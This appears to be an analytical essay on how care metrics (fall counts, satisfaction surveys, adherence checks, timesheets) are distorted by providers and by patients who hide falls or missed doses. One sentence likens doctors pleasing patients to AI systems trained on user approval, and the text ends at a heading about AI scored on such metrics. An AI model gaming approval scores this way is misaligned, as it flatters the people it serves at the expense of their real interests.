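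The changes that followed the payment rules are easier to document for alarms than for walking. Hospitals have since relied more on alarms and other unproven strategies, according to *Alarm with care*, the protocol for a trial that aims to reduce alarm use. The review of alarm research found no studies from US hospitals in the decade before 2008 and 13 in the decade after, though this reflects researchers' interest more than hospital practice. Researchers tried a toilet alarm because some hospitals required staff to stay within arm's length of high-risk patients on the toilet.

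The alarms may not even lower the fall count. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* cites a 2018 review that pooled two trials and found a relative risk of falling of 0.93 with alarms. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms could greatly reduce the risk or double it. In a later trial, the odds of falling were higher with alarms (odds ratio 1.54, interval 0.91 to 2.61), though chance could explain this. Research cited in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* found that 52% of activations are false alarms. A patient who sets off an alarm whenever she reaches for her slippers may decide to stay in bed, even though nothing physically restrains her.

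Physical restraint isn't a sure way to prevent falls. The American nursing-home assessment lists trunk restraints, such as belts and vests, among six risk factors for falling. In HHS OIG's study of serious falls, homes had recorded a trunk restraint for fewer than 1% of the residents, but few residents may wear one in the first place, so we can't tell from that figure whether restraints prevent falls. CMS also publishes the share of long-stay residents in physical restraints and the share whose ability to walk independently has worsened. A home that kept its falls low by keeping people still might have worse results on those measures.

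The argument that fall targets make people less mobile is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they do. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how much patients walked before and after the payment rule, both in hospitals it covered and in hospitals it didn't. Alarm counts are a poor substitute because a ward can keep people in bed without using alarms.

Staff can also reduce falls without asking people to sit still. HHS OIG's study of home care says agencies can recommend exercise programmes, changes to the home and adjustments to medicines. RTI International cites a review of trials in older people living at home, which found that programmes combining several such measures may reduce the rate of falls. That finding is tentative, and it may not apply to nursing homes.

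A fall count may not show the benefit of such a programme. If exercise halves the 84-year-old woman's risk of falling per hour on her feet, and gives her the confidence to be up for four hours a day instead of two, she will still fall about one and a half times a year. Her agency's score will not change, even though she has more time on her feet for tasks such as making her own breakfast.

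## Do satisfied people receive better care?

A fall count doesn't measure whether people spend more of the day on their feet, but they can report it if asked. Payers survey the people who receive care because nobody else is present for all of it. They know whether the worker came late, spoke roughly or forgot their breakfast. They are less able to judge whether the dose of a heart medicine is right, so a single overall rating will mix what they know with what they have to guess.

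### Ratings and reports

A satisfaction rating is a person's judgement of their care, such as a score from 0 to 10 for the agency. Experience reports describe what happened, such as whether help came when the person asked for it. Ratings depend on expectations as well as care, so a man who expected neglect may give a nine to visits that his neighbour would give a six. Expectations affect experience reports less, although "the nurse listened carefully" is still partly a judgement.

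Patients can be satisfied with a hospital overall and still report gaps in their care. *Changes in Patient Satisfaction Related to Hospital Renovation*, by Siddiqui, Zuccarelli and colleagues, compares patients' ratings of a Baltimore hospital before and after some of its wards moved to a new building. Before the move, 75% of patients on those wards rated the hospital 9 or 10 out of 10, but only 62% said they always got help with the toilet as soon as they wanted it, and 47% said staff always described the side effects of new medicines. A manager who looked only at the overall rating would not have known how many patients had to wait for help with the toilet.

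Medicare's survey of home health patients, HHCAHPS, asks them both to rate their agency and to report what its staff did. CMS uses the results in calculating incentive payments to agencies. According to Home Health Line, the July 2026 figures show that 85% of patients rated their agency 9 or 10, and 82% said the team had discussed medicines, pain and home safety with them.

A revised questionnaire replaced the old one in April 2026, but CMS will not publish the modified measures until October 2027, according to *CAHPS Insider* (2026), a newsletter from the survey firm NRC Health. In the meantime, CMS plans to keep publishing the overall rating and patients' willingness to recommend the agency, and to send agencies the other new scores confidentially, according to Fields Research, another survey firm. For more than a year, then, families will see new answers only to the two questions that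 depend most on expectations.

### Who gets a questionnaire, and who returns it

Every month each agency sends a survey firm a list of the patients it visited. The firm removes those who aren't eligible, draws a random sample and contacts them by post, by telephone or both. CMS's *The Home Health Care CAHPS® Survey Part B* lists who is ineligible. People who have died by the time the firm draws the sample drop out, and so do people in hospice, people with fewer than two skilled visits in two months, and people who get only unskilled help from an aide. The survey would therefore miss the woman with heart failure unless a nurse or therapist also visited her. (The survey firm in the earlier example would have to be working for somebody other than Medicare.)

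The respondents' average age is 79, according to CMS's *The Home Health Care CAHPS® Survey Part A*. The survey doesn't exclude people with dementia, so a man with advanced dementia can receive a questionnaire. Either a relative answers for him or nobody does. A daughter who lives two hours away may know that the agency returns her calls but not how the worker speaks to her father in the bath. CMS adjusts agencies' scores for proxy responses because proxies answer differently on average, but the adjustment can't add information that a proxy doesn't have.

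Most people who get the questionnaire don't return it. Home Health Line puts the latest response rate at 22%, down from 23%. Response rates are also low in England's yearly survey of adults who receive long-term social care. According to *Personal social services ASCS report, England*, the rate fell every year from 27.1% in 2020–21 to 24.4% in 2024–25. In the latest round, 60,495 of the 643,050 eligible people answered, so the published figures are based on about one eligible person in eleven.

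A low response rate doesn't distort a ranking of agencies if the clients who reply are like those who don't, or differ from them in the same way at every agency. Suppose that 80% of the clients at each of two agencies are happy enough to give a 9 or 10. At one agency, happy and unhappy clients are equally likely to reply, so it scores 80%. At the other, 24% of the happy clients reply but only 14% of the unhappy ones, perhaps because the unhappy ones are more tired and ill, so it scores 87%. Both agencies have a response rate of 22%, so nobody could detect the bias from the response rate. Sending out more questionnaires would reduce the random error in the second agency's score but not the bias.

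CMS adjusts satisfaction scores for patients' age, education, language, whether they live alone, and how they rate their own physical and mental health. This helps when one agency's respondents are older or sicker than another's, but not when patients' feelings about an agency affect whether they respond.

### How far chance moves a ranking

An agency needs at least 40 completed surveys over four quarters to receive an HHCAHPS star rating, though CMS sets a target of 300. CMS expects 300 answers to give a margin of error of about five percentage points in either direction, assuming half the patients give the top answer. At the real average of 85%, the margin is about four points with 300 answers and eleven with 40.

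The table shows what this does to a ranking. It assumes simple random samples and ignores non-response, so the real noise is probably larger.

| If the true average is 85% | 40 answers each | 300 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Typical best score among 20 identical agencies | 95% | 89% |
| Typical worst score among 20 identical agencies | 74% | 81% |
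| Chance that an agency with a true 83% matches or beats one with a true 87% | over a third | under a tenth |

A family that compares 20 small agencies could see a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst scores even if the agencies' true scores were identical. If the true scores instead have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability is about 0.44 with 40 answers and 0.85 with 300.

CMS's publication method hides some of this noise. Each quarterly update replaces the oldest quarter with the newest, so successive scores share three-quarters of their answers and are usually close. An agency that had a lucky spring keeps the benefit for a year, and the regressional effect appears only when those answers drop out.

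American hospitals have more survey responses. The scores published in April 2026 used about 2.32 million surveys from 4,349 hospitals, according to HCAHPS Online's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026). That is an average of about 530 per hospital. But a hospital needs only 25 for its results to count, according to HCAHPS Online's *HCAHPS Survey Individual Question Top-Box Scores* (2026).

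Because 85% of home health patients already give the top answer, their survey can hardly be used to distinguish a good agency from an excellent one, however many people reply. Scores on questions about specific events often have more room to rise. In the April 2026 hospital figures, only 49% of patients gave the top answer on whether staff had explained side effects.

### Satisfaction and death

Even a precise satisfaction score would be of little use if satisfied patients received no better care. In a much-cited study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), satisfied patients were more likely to die. The study used a national American survey that follows people for two years. In the survey, 51,946 adults answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The study also tracked deaths among 36,428 of them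 over an average of 3.9 years.

"The Cost of Satisfaction" compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for income, insurance, illness, health and earlier use of care. The most satisfied were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department (odds ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.00) but more likely to be admitted to hospital (1.12, 1.02 to 1.23). They spent about 9% more on prescription drugs and had a higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.26, 1.05 to 1.53).

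Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and some harm. Sick people might also rate their doctors highly because they see them more and come to rely on them, and then die of their illness. To check for this, the researchers left out people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44.

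Hays, a co-author of a later reanalysis of the same data, objected that the effect was implausibly large, since it would make a good experience with one's doctor more dangerous than a major chronic disease. He also thought the survey may have missed how severe people's illnesses were. The reanalysis separated deaths that health care could have prevented from deaths that it could not. In slides on the results, Hays reports a hazard ratio of at least 1.2 for the unpreventable deaths among the most satisfied quarter of patients. Poor care is unlikely to explain these deaths, although an unnecessary operation can also kill someone with an untreatable disease.

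The original group returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 people and 907 deaths, all within the two years of the survey. With adjustment only for age, sex, income and similar characteristics, the most satisfied quarter died about as often as the least satisfied (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.73 to 1.14). After adjustment for people's own reports of their health as well, the odds ratio rose to 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98). Further adjustment for smoking, illnesses and use of care left it at 1.59. The association appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

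Jerant and colleagues argue that this counts against the objection about hidden illness, because the association appeared when they adjusted for health and did not shrink when they adjusted further. But the adjustment could have created the association. People who tend to see things favourably may rate both their doctors and their own health generously. A cheerful woman who is rather ill and a gloomy woman who is quite well may then both describe their health as "good". An analyst who compares people with the same self-rated health would match these two and find that the cheerful woman, who rates her doctor more highly, is more likely to die. Such cases would produce a strong association with the adjustment and none without it, as in the study.

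The later adjustments are a weak test of this explanation. In the final model, for instance, the number of chronic illnesses hardly predicted death (odds ratio 0.95 for each additional illness). It is also hard to believe that being very satisfied with one's doctor is nearly as dangerous as smoking (odds ratio 1.79 in the same model), as the results would imply if they were causal.

Most other research has found the opposite. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* summarises a review by Doyle and colleagues of 55 studies on how patients' experience relates to the safety and effectiveness of care. About 77% of the results showed a positive association, 22% showed none and under 1% showed a negative one. (These must be shares of individual results rather than of studies, since one study in 55 would be 1.8%.) The primer also cites work that links higher satisfaction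 with fewer hospital readmissions. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* reports that counties where the public rates health facilities lower tend to have higher mortality.

Almost all of this research is observational too, and a good outcome can produce a good rating, because a patient who recovers quickly has more to be pleased about. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, a national study of 10,157 adults, found that people with better physical and mental health were more satisfied, as were people whose care cost more. Satisfaction also varies with things other than the provider. In the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, 18 of the 43 factors linked to satisfaction were characteristics of the patient, such as age and income.

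Satisfied patients probably receive somewhat safer care on average, and the evidence that satisfaction endangers them is weak. Neither side has shown that care becomes safer when a provider tries to raise its score. The link between satisfaction and better care is less certain for frail older people, because Fenton and colleagues cite a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of their care.

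### New buildings, same staff

If a provider improves the surroundings but doesn't change the care, any rise in patients' ratings of the care must come from something other than the care. The Baltimore hospital provided a good test in May 2012, when it moved 12 clinical units into a new building with gardens, art, quieter corridors and places for relatives to sleep. The doctors and nurses moved with their patients. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 1,648 surveys from these units before the move with 1,373 after it, using units that did not move as a control group.

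| Share giving the top answer | Moved units, before and after | Other units, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant décor | 34% and 65% | 42% and 47% |
| Room cleanliness | 49% and 69% | 52% and 59% |
| Courtesy of the cleaner | 60% and 68% | 61% and 67% |
| Doctors listened carefully | 81% and 81% | 78% and 77% |
| Hospital rated 9 or 10 | 75% and 83% | 76% and 78% |

Patients liked the rooms much more and their doctors no more than before. Even the cleaners gained little on those in the old wards, although patients thought the rooms far cleaner. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that patients can tell the building from the care, and for questions about particular staff this is mostly right. (Ratings of the nurses' friendliness did rise somewhat more in the new building.)

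The overall rating, by contrast, rose by eight points in the moved units and two in the others. The researchers count only one of four overall measures as improved, but their tables show three with p-values below 0.05. A payer who rewards hospitals for their overall rating would therefore pay for the new building as if it were better nursing. This is a causal failure if the payer funds renovations in the hope of better care. The higher rating need not reflect patient bias, since all the moved patients now had private rooms, compared with 70% before, and sick people value a quiet night.

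A smaller study, *Patient satisfaction is biased by renovations to the interior* (Tièche, da Costa and Streit, 2016), suggests otherwise. It surveyed 153 patients of a Swiss practice with two family doctors before the practice redecorated its reception and waiting room, and 153 afterwards. The consulting rooms stayed the same. On a scale from 1 to 6, ratings of the office's appearance rose by 0.26 after adjustment, and ratings of the doctors' own qualities, such as expertise and empathy, rose by 0.15 (interval 0.04 to 0.27).

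That increase is small, but most patients had already given the doctors a 5 or a 6, so the ratings had little room to rise. The study had no control group, and the staff told patients in the second round that the questionnaire was a follow-up to the renovation, which may have prompted kinder answers. Gauthey, Tièche and Streit (2018), in *Interior renovation of a general practitioner office leads to a perceptual bias*, reported that most of the increase in the doctors' ratings had disappeared after 14 months (0.05, interval −0.06 to 0.15). The increase returned after a second renovation, which makes coincidence less likely, though that renovation also included the treatment rooms.

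I would give the hospital study more weight than the practice, because it had controls and about ten times as many patients. Another hospital study, *The times they are a-changin'*, had a similar result for staff. It followed a hospital through a redevelopment, and patients praised the new facilities, but their answers about kindness and respect didn't change.

### When good care means saying no

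Patients sometimes ask for treatment that is bad for them. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, which don't work on viruses, and a patient with back pain may want opioids, which could leave him dependent. A good doctor will sometimes refuse, and refusing lowers the doctor's satisfaction scores. Jerant and colleagues cite their own earlier study, which found that patients were less satisfied when a doctor had denied their requests. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order scans for new back pain, even though such scans seldom help.

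Suppose 100 patients ask a practice for antibiotics and 20 of them need the drug. The practice gets top marks from 90% of the patients who receive it and 70% of those who don't. If it prescribes correctly, it scores 74%. If its doctors also take the time to explain each refusal, so that 85% of the refused patients give top marks, it scores 86%. A practice can score above 86% only by giving antibiotics to people who don't need them.

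A higher score can mean kinder doctors and clearer explanations below that level, but above it means worse care. A payer who picks the practices with the highest scores therefore runs into an extremal failure, even if no doctor has thought about the survey. If doctors prescribe to raise their scores, the failure is adversarial. Developers who train AI systems on users' approval face a similar problem.

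In home care, a woman recovering from a broken hip may ask the worker to dress her, even though her therapist wants her to practise dressing herself. The worker will probably get a higher satisfaction score that week for doing as she asks.

The best-known dispute of this kind was over the American hospital survey, which used to ask patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Many doctors feared that these questions rewarded hospitals for prescribing opioids. CMS removed the pain scores from its payment formula, replaced the questions in 2018 with ones about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain, and dropped those too in 2019. It acted to remove a possible pressure to prescribe, not in response to proof that the questions had increased prescribing.

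The Baltimore figures suggest that the two original questions differed in how much they rewarded a prescription. Before the move, 63% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, but 78% said staff always did everything they could. So at least some patients whose pain was not always well controlled still gave staff full credit for trying. A doctor who declines to raise an opioid dose may lose marks on the pain control question but keep them on the question about staff effort, if she explains why and offers something else. But as Fenton and colleagues point out, such conversations take longer, and many doctors may find them hard to fit in.

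### How a provider could raise its score

None of these sources measures how often providers manipulate surveys, but HHCAHPS rules leave an opening. The survey firm samples patients at random from a list the agency provides, so an agency could leave off patients it expects to give low ratings. If an agency has 100 eligible patients, 85 of whom would give a 9 or 10, and it omits five of the other 15, its expected score rises from 85% to 89%. A missing name could also be a clerical error. CMS could find omissions by checking the lists against the claims that agencies submit for payment, much as investigators used hospital claims to find unreported falls.

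CMS's adjustments to satisfaction scores make some allowance for patients who are ill or live alone, so an agency gains less by turning them away. The adjustments don't reduce what an agency gains by turning away people who are likely to complain.

Agencies have less scope to choose a favorable time for the survey, because the survey firm must start within three weeks of the end of each month and finish within six weeks. A provider that runs its own survey has no such limit. The Swiss practice's doctors got better ratings two months after the redecoration was finished than they did a year later, so a less scrupulous practice could time its survey to follow redecoration.

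Coaching is the hardest to detect. A worker who tells clients in the last week that "anything below a nine counts against me" may be telling the truth, since the published score is the share of 9s and 10s. If 9% of an agency's clients would have given it an 8, and a third of them give a 9 instead, the score rises by three percentage points. With 300 answers a year, that increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

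The person who hands out a questionnaire can affect the answers without coaching anyone. In the Swiss practice, medical assistants gave patients the questionnaire, collected it before the patients left, and received very high marks themselves. About 85% of patients replied to the first two surveys, a far higher rate than in any postal survey of home care. But patients who hand their answers to the person they have just rated may answer out of gratitude or fear. Postal questionnaires give patients more privacy, but most people don't return them.

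## How do people receiving care change the numbers?

Patients who hand a questionnaire back to the person they have rated may raise that person's score without anyone asking them to. People receiving care can also affect the other three metrics by getting rid of medicine before anyone counts it, getting up after a fall and telling nobody, or confirming that a 20-minute visit lasted an hour. Some do it for money, but others fear that an accurate record could make them lose something, such as a doctor's goodwill or their home.

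### Inhalers emptied before a clinic visit

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Lung Health Study, a five-year trial that tested whether counselling to stop smoking and regular use of an inhaler would slow mild to moderate lung disease in smokers. Researchers tracked this by asking participants how often they used their inhalers and by weighing the canisters, which get lighter with every puff. They also fitted the inhalers of 101 participants with a device that logged the date and time of each puff, but didn't tell those participants what it was for.

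According to *Unpredictability of deception in compliance with physician-prescribed bronchodilator inhaler use* (2000), 30 of these 101 people fired their inhaler more than 100 times within three hours at least once in the first year. Most of these episodes came shortly before a clinic visit, which suggests that the participants were hiding how little they had used the medicine. Their own reports and canister weights looked much like everyone else's, and only the device showed that they had followed the schedule less closely. The researchers found no warning signs in age, smoking, lung function, symptoms or medical history.

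Canister weight, like a pill count, shows only that the medicine is gone. The electronic log is harder to fake, but it records only that the inhaler was fired, so somebody who fired it into the air at the right times every day would have a perfect record.

### Blood tests against pill counts

People can also hide missed doses from several checks at once. The VOICE trial tested whether tenofovir, an HIV drug, could prevent infection in 5,029 women in South Africa, Zimbabwe and Uganda. The women were supposed to use tablets or a vaginal gel every day. Each month, staff interviewed them and pharmacists counted the products they returned. Every three months, the women also answered recorded audio questions on a computer, which gave them more privacy.

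van der Straten, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures*, compared these reports with drug levels in blood or vaginal swabs from 472 women on the active products. They set a low bar. A woman failed the drug test only if her level was consistent with no use at all in the past week.

| Share who appeared not to be using the product | Tablets | Gel |
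|---|---|---|
| Drug test | 69% | 65% |
| Count of returned products | 8% | 6% |
| Computer interview | 6% | 6% |
| Face-to-face interview | 4% | 2% |

Combining the three ordinary checks hardly helped. Given one woman who had used the tablets and one who hadn't, a model based on all three would correctly identify the non-user about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Women's reports of not taking the drug were much more reliable than their reports of taking it. All 11 women in the tablet group who told an interviewer they had taken no tablets that week tested negative for the drug, but so did 197 of the 295 who said they had taken at least one dose.

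Related interview studies found that the women had joined the trial, and stayed in it, for good health care and regular HIV tests, but were afraid of the products. They probably hid their non-use to stay in the trial, even though counsellors had tried to be non-judgemental. In *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis*, a set of interviews with VOICE participants in Johannesburg, few women acknowledged lasting non-use. They spoke of skipping a couple of doses, often because they disliked the side effects.

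Other studies besides VOICE have found overstated adherence. *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, a paper on a similar trial, FEM-PrEP, cites a herpes-drug trial in which pill counts put adherence at 90% but only 55% of participants had the drug in their urine. In iPrEx, another HIV-prevention trial, pill counts and self-reports put adherence at 93%, while drug tests suggested that about half the participants were taking their pills. *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study* reports that, in a study of 130 women, 21% said they had deliberately overstated their adherence at least some of the time.

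People sometimes report their adherence truthfully, however. The Partners PrEP trial enrolled couples in which only one partner had HIV, and blood tests, electronic monitoring and the participants' own accounts all showed high adherence. Those participants had an obvious reason to take the tablets, since their partners had HIV.

All these people were trial volunteers, not people in long-term care, and the VOICE women were 25 on average. An 84-year-old whose care worker hands her the morning tablets has less opportunity to throw away a month's supply. She has no trial place to lose, but she may fear being scolded or having someone reassess whether she can manage at home. So the trials show that people can hide non-use from every ordinary check, but they don't show how many home-care clients do.

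### Falls that nobody hears about

A person who falls at home may be the only witness, whereas a hospital knew about the serious falls that nursing homes left out of their assessments. *Falls prevention at GP practices* cites earlier research that family doctors know about only 20–30% of their patients' falls. In *Understanding health care needs among Veterans with Parkinson's disease*, about 62% of respondents had reported falls to their Parkinson's doctor and 73% to the person who helped care for them, but 19% of those who fell had told nobody. *A quarter of older people keep their falls secret* reports a survey in which 26% of 2,000 people aged 65 and over had hidden a fall at home from family and friends. A company that provides a connected-care platform commissioned the survey, which is reason for some caution about the figure.

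People who don't report a fall aren't always hiding it. *Underreporting of Fall Injuries of Older Adults* compared the survey answers of 47,215 Americans on Medicare with their medical claims. Among those with a fall injury that Medicare had paid to treat, 72% didn't mention one when an interviewer asked about the past two years. Many had probably forgotten, since only 27% of those whose injury needed hospital care failed to report it. The claims may also be wrong about which injuries came from falls.

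People also disagree with researchers about what a fall is. Haar (2018), in *Community-Dwelling Older People and Falls Reporting*, interviewed ten older people who lived alone and found that they didn't call an event a fall unless it had consequences. They might mention such an event to friends as a joke, but rarely to a doctor. In *Age-related vs. disease-related*, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about falls or trouble walking was that the problem seemed unimportant. In *Attitudes of older people with mild dementia and mild cognitive impairment*, seven patients said they had never fallen, but incidents that a professional would probably have counted as falls came up in the interviews with three of them.

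Others do hide falls, often because they fear what will happen next. Merck Manuals' *Falls in Older Adults* tells doctors that many patients fear having their activities restricted or being moved into an institution. Catona (2020) interviewed 72 older Americans for *Older Adults' Perceptions of Falls and Falls Prevention* and found a common belief that people who fall end up in nursing homes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I don't want to be a burden*, studied 19 older people in the Chinese city of Changsha and found that some hid minor falls so that their children wouldn't worry, while the same wish made others more careful.

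Young, Ruddock and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Falls*, spoke to 25 British dialysis patients who had fallen in the past six months. Most had told a professional, but they felt the professional wasn't interested, and they got no specific advice. Those who kept quiet thought falls were a normal part of dialysis and old age, that it was their own fault, or that nothing could be done. Some feared a hospital admission.

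People's behaviour after a fall is better evidence than their answers in an interview. *Inability to get up after falling* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls. In 141 of these, the person was alone, couldn't get up and had a call alarm. In 113 of the 141 (80%), they didn't use it to get help. One woman was wearing her alarm but didn't use it "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another wanted to get up by herself and was annoyed at having to be helped. Some had left the pendant on a chair or bedside table, and one man's alarm didn't work because of a power cut the day before.

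Their fear of losing their home has some basis. Of the 38 people in the study who weren't yet in care and had been unable to get up after a fall, 11 moved into long-term care within a year. Most of them might well have moved anyway, because the frailty that keeps someone on the floor also increases their need for care, but neighbours see only that the person fell and then had to leave.

If people report falls only to workers they trust, judging agencies by their fall counts can penalise those that earn that trust. Suppose the clients of two agencies each fall 100 times a year. The first agency's clients report 60 of their falls, while the second's report only 30 because that agency calls for a reassessment after every reported fall. A payer who compares the counts will think the first agency is twice as dangerous, although it knows more about its clients and has a better chance of preventing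 the next fall.

### Praise from people who depend on the staff

The same motives can affect satisfaction scores. In *There is more to life than risk avoidance*, a study of older people's experiences of falls, some residents thought it important not to show pain after a fall, and told staff and relatives that the injury was less serious than it was. A resident who plays down an injury to spare the staff may well play down complaints about meals too. Dependence can make people reluctant to speak up even within a family. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a 76-year-old woman wouldn't ask for changes that might make her home safer because the house belonged to her son.

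A satisfaction score can reflect gratitude and still be accurate. If a resident gives a home top marks because a night worker sat with her after her husband died, she is reporting on the care. The score becomes misleading when she gives the same marks because that worker will be taking her to the toilet tonight and she is afraid of being handled roughly.

Politeness does limited damage to a ranking of homes if it is equally common in all of them. Suppose 80% of residents in one home and 60% in another are content, and half of the discontented residents in both homes give top marks anyway. The homes score 90% and 80%, so the gap has halved but the better home still leads. Now suppose only 10% of discontented residents in the better home give top marks, while 60% do in the worse home because they are afraid of the staff. The worse home now leads, with 84% to the better home's 82%.

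Anonymous questionnaires are the obvious remedy, but their effect on satisfaction scores is hard to test. If residents complain more on paper than to an interviewer, the difference alone doesn't show which answers are true. In VOICE, drug levels provided an independent check on reported use. Among tablet users, face-to-face interviews were accurate for 36% of women and computer questionnaires for 38%. For the gel, the figures were 39% and 41%. The computer may have reduced the most exaggerated claims among gel users, since the share who claimed daily use despite no sign of any use was 54% on the computer and 69% face to face. There was no such difference for tablets.

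van der Straten and colleagues suggest that privacy may not produce honesty where stigma is strong and people are ambivalent about the research. This may apply in a care home too, even though the subject is far less sensitive. If only six residents are well enough to fill in a form, the manager can guess who wrote that the night staff shout, whether or not the form has a name on it.

### False timesheets

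A client's cooperation also makes it much easier to falsify visit minutes. If workers log in from the client's landline, the client can make the call while the worker is elsewhere, because the log shows only that somebody used that telephone. For example, a worker might claim five hours a week that she never works and give the client a share of the pay. The payer loses money, and the recorded minutes include care that the client never received.

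The woman with heart failure and her care worker might also keep a false log without stealing anything. Suppose the state authorises 30 minutes a day. On Mondays her daughter has already helped her wash, so the worker stays 10 minutes. On Thursdays the worker stays 50 minutes to wash and set her hair. If they log 30 minutes for both visits, the total is right even though each entry is wrong, and the woman gets her care when it is useful to her. An inspector who compared the log with the worker's movements would find a 20-minute discrepancy on Monday and couldn't tell from that alone whether it was theft.

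Medicine schedules can fit people's lives just as badly. In the Johannesburg interviews, one woman said she had missed doses of her gel because she was at school when they were due. She admitted this, but someone who expected a reprimand might have recorded the doses as taken.

Neither party to a false timesheet has much reason to report it, so known cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is. They probably over-represent theft, because investigators look for missing money. A client also may not agree freely. If only one worker will come on Sundays, she may sign whatever that worker gives her.

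### Is the client an adversary?

Emptying an inhaler before a check is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. The clinic wants people to inhale the medicine and approves when the canister is light, so they make it lighter without inhaling. This is both a normal cobra effect and gaming, since the clinic would reject the method, but other distortions are harder to classify.

| Reason for the wrong number | Example | Is it adversarial? |
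|---|---|---|
| Gain | A client and a worker split the pay for visits that never happened | Yes |
| Self-protection | A woman hides a fall because she expects a report to cost her her home | Yes, since she is responding to how others use the report |
| Courtesy | A resident praises the breakfast to spare the cook | Usually not, since she would do so if nobody kept score |
| Inability | A man with dementia forgets that he fell | No |

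Residents who misreport because they can't answer accurately or want to be polite still make the metric less accurate. If a home has many residents who can't remember their falls, its reported count will be low for reasons unrelated to safety, and a payer who selects homes by that count will favour it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, memory is an ignored additional cause of the score, which worsens the regressional effect. Trying to catch these residents in a lie would be pointless and unkind, because they aren't lying.

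Self-protection is the hardest motive to judge. Manheim and Garrabrant's model doesn't rank the parties' goals, and in care the principal's goal is normally the good of the person who is hiding something. If she hides a fall to avoid an unwanted move, a payer who objects must argue either that it knows better than she does what is good for her, or that it wouldn't respond as she fears. The second is easier to defend, but only if it is true. If every reported fall does lead to pressure to move, her silence is evidence that the payer is using the fall count badly.

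That defence doesn't cover everyone. A client who takes a share of the pay for visits that never happened is using money meant for care, and satisfying her wish for that money isn't part of the care's purpose. Trial participants owe something to the people who will rely on the results. According to van der Straten and colleagues, daily tablets reduce the risk of HIV by more than 90% when drug levels show high adherence, yet VOICE found no protection overall. Without blood tests, the researchers would have struggled to tell whether the drug didn't work or most women weren't taking it.

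### When silence does harm

Concealment can also hurt the person who does it, as when a doctor raises the dose for a patient who secretly takes half her tablets. With falls, much of the danger comes from lying on the floor for a long time, which can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia. The Cambridge study recorded 38 falls in which someone with an alarm was alone, couldn't get up and lay on the floor for more than an hour. In 37 of them, the person hadn't used the alarm. Of the 28 falls in which someone did use it, only one or perhaps two led to such a long wait.

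People who had lain on the floor for an hour or more were also more likely to have had a serious injury (adjusted odds ratio 4.2, interval 1.2 to 14.8) and a fall-related hospital admission (4.0, interval 1.3 to 12.3). The injury may have caused the long wait, because someone with a broken hip can't get up. Still, the woman who didn't use her alarm because she feared hospital risked being admitted in a worse state.

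Many of the people who lay on the floor longest may not have chosen to stay silent. Severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor (odds ratio 8.1, interval 2.1 to 31.0), and Fleming and Brayne think people with this impairment are probably the least likely to summon help. Respecting some people's decision not to call doesn't justify leaving people on the floor who couldn't work out how to call.

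Some of the dialysis patients also kept quiet about their falls because they mistakenly thought nothing could be done. Patients who had attended a falls prevention programme found it useful. But the pessimism had some basis, since other patients had reported falls and got no help, or couldn't attend a programme because it clashed with dialysis.

### What closer monitoring does

Telling people about a monitor can make their records more accurate. In the Lung Health Study, another 135 participants knew from the start that the device logged their inhaler use. Only one of them dumped medication by firing the inhaler more than 100 times within three hours, compared with 30 of the 101 who didn't know. *Improving inhaler adherence in a clinical trial* (Nides, Tashkin and colleagues, 1993) used the same device. According to a reader's summary on the website Occupational Asthma Reference, adherence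 was 60.2% in a group that received feedback from the log and 40.4% in the control group, and dumping stopped in the feedback group.

Either the knowledge or the feedback could explain the higher adherence, so the result doesn't show that surveillance alone makes people take their medicine. The participants had also volunteered for a trial, and they didn't risk losing their homes if the log looked bad. Van der Straten and colleagues want accurate, real-time monitoring in future HIV-prevention trials, but they say such rapid feedback still needs to be tested to see whether it works.

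Older people may avoid devices meant to keep them safe at home. One participant in the Cambridge study refused a pendant because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. According to her daughter, she also often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off because she was afraid of pulling the alarm cord instead of the light cord. The alarm system may therefore have led her to cross the bathroom in the dark.

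Automatic fall detectors would help people who can't press a button, as Fleming and Brayne point out, but would also take away other people's choice not to call. The researchers note that video cameras in some American care homes raise questions about privacy and dignity, and suggest checking on residents with dementia more often as one alternative. Their study didn't test cameras or detectors, so it can't show how many people would refuse care that included them.

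Finding more falls also helps only if people accept the care they are then offered. In *Falls prevention at GP practices*, doctors recorded a fall in the past year or a fear of falling in about half of the frail patients aged 75 and over who contacted them. Only 37% of these patients received preventive care. The main reason others went without was that they thought it was too intensive or too much trouble.

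People may also report more falls if somebody asks. Only one of the 25 dialysis patients recalled a professional asking about falls without first being told of one. Haar suggests that older people may also remember and report more falls if the person asking explains that a fall without an injury still counts.

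## What changes when an AI system is scored on these metrics?

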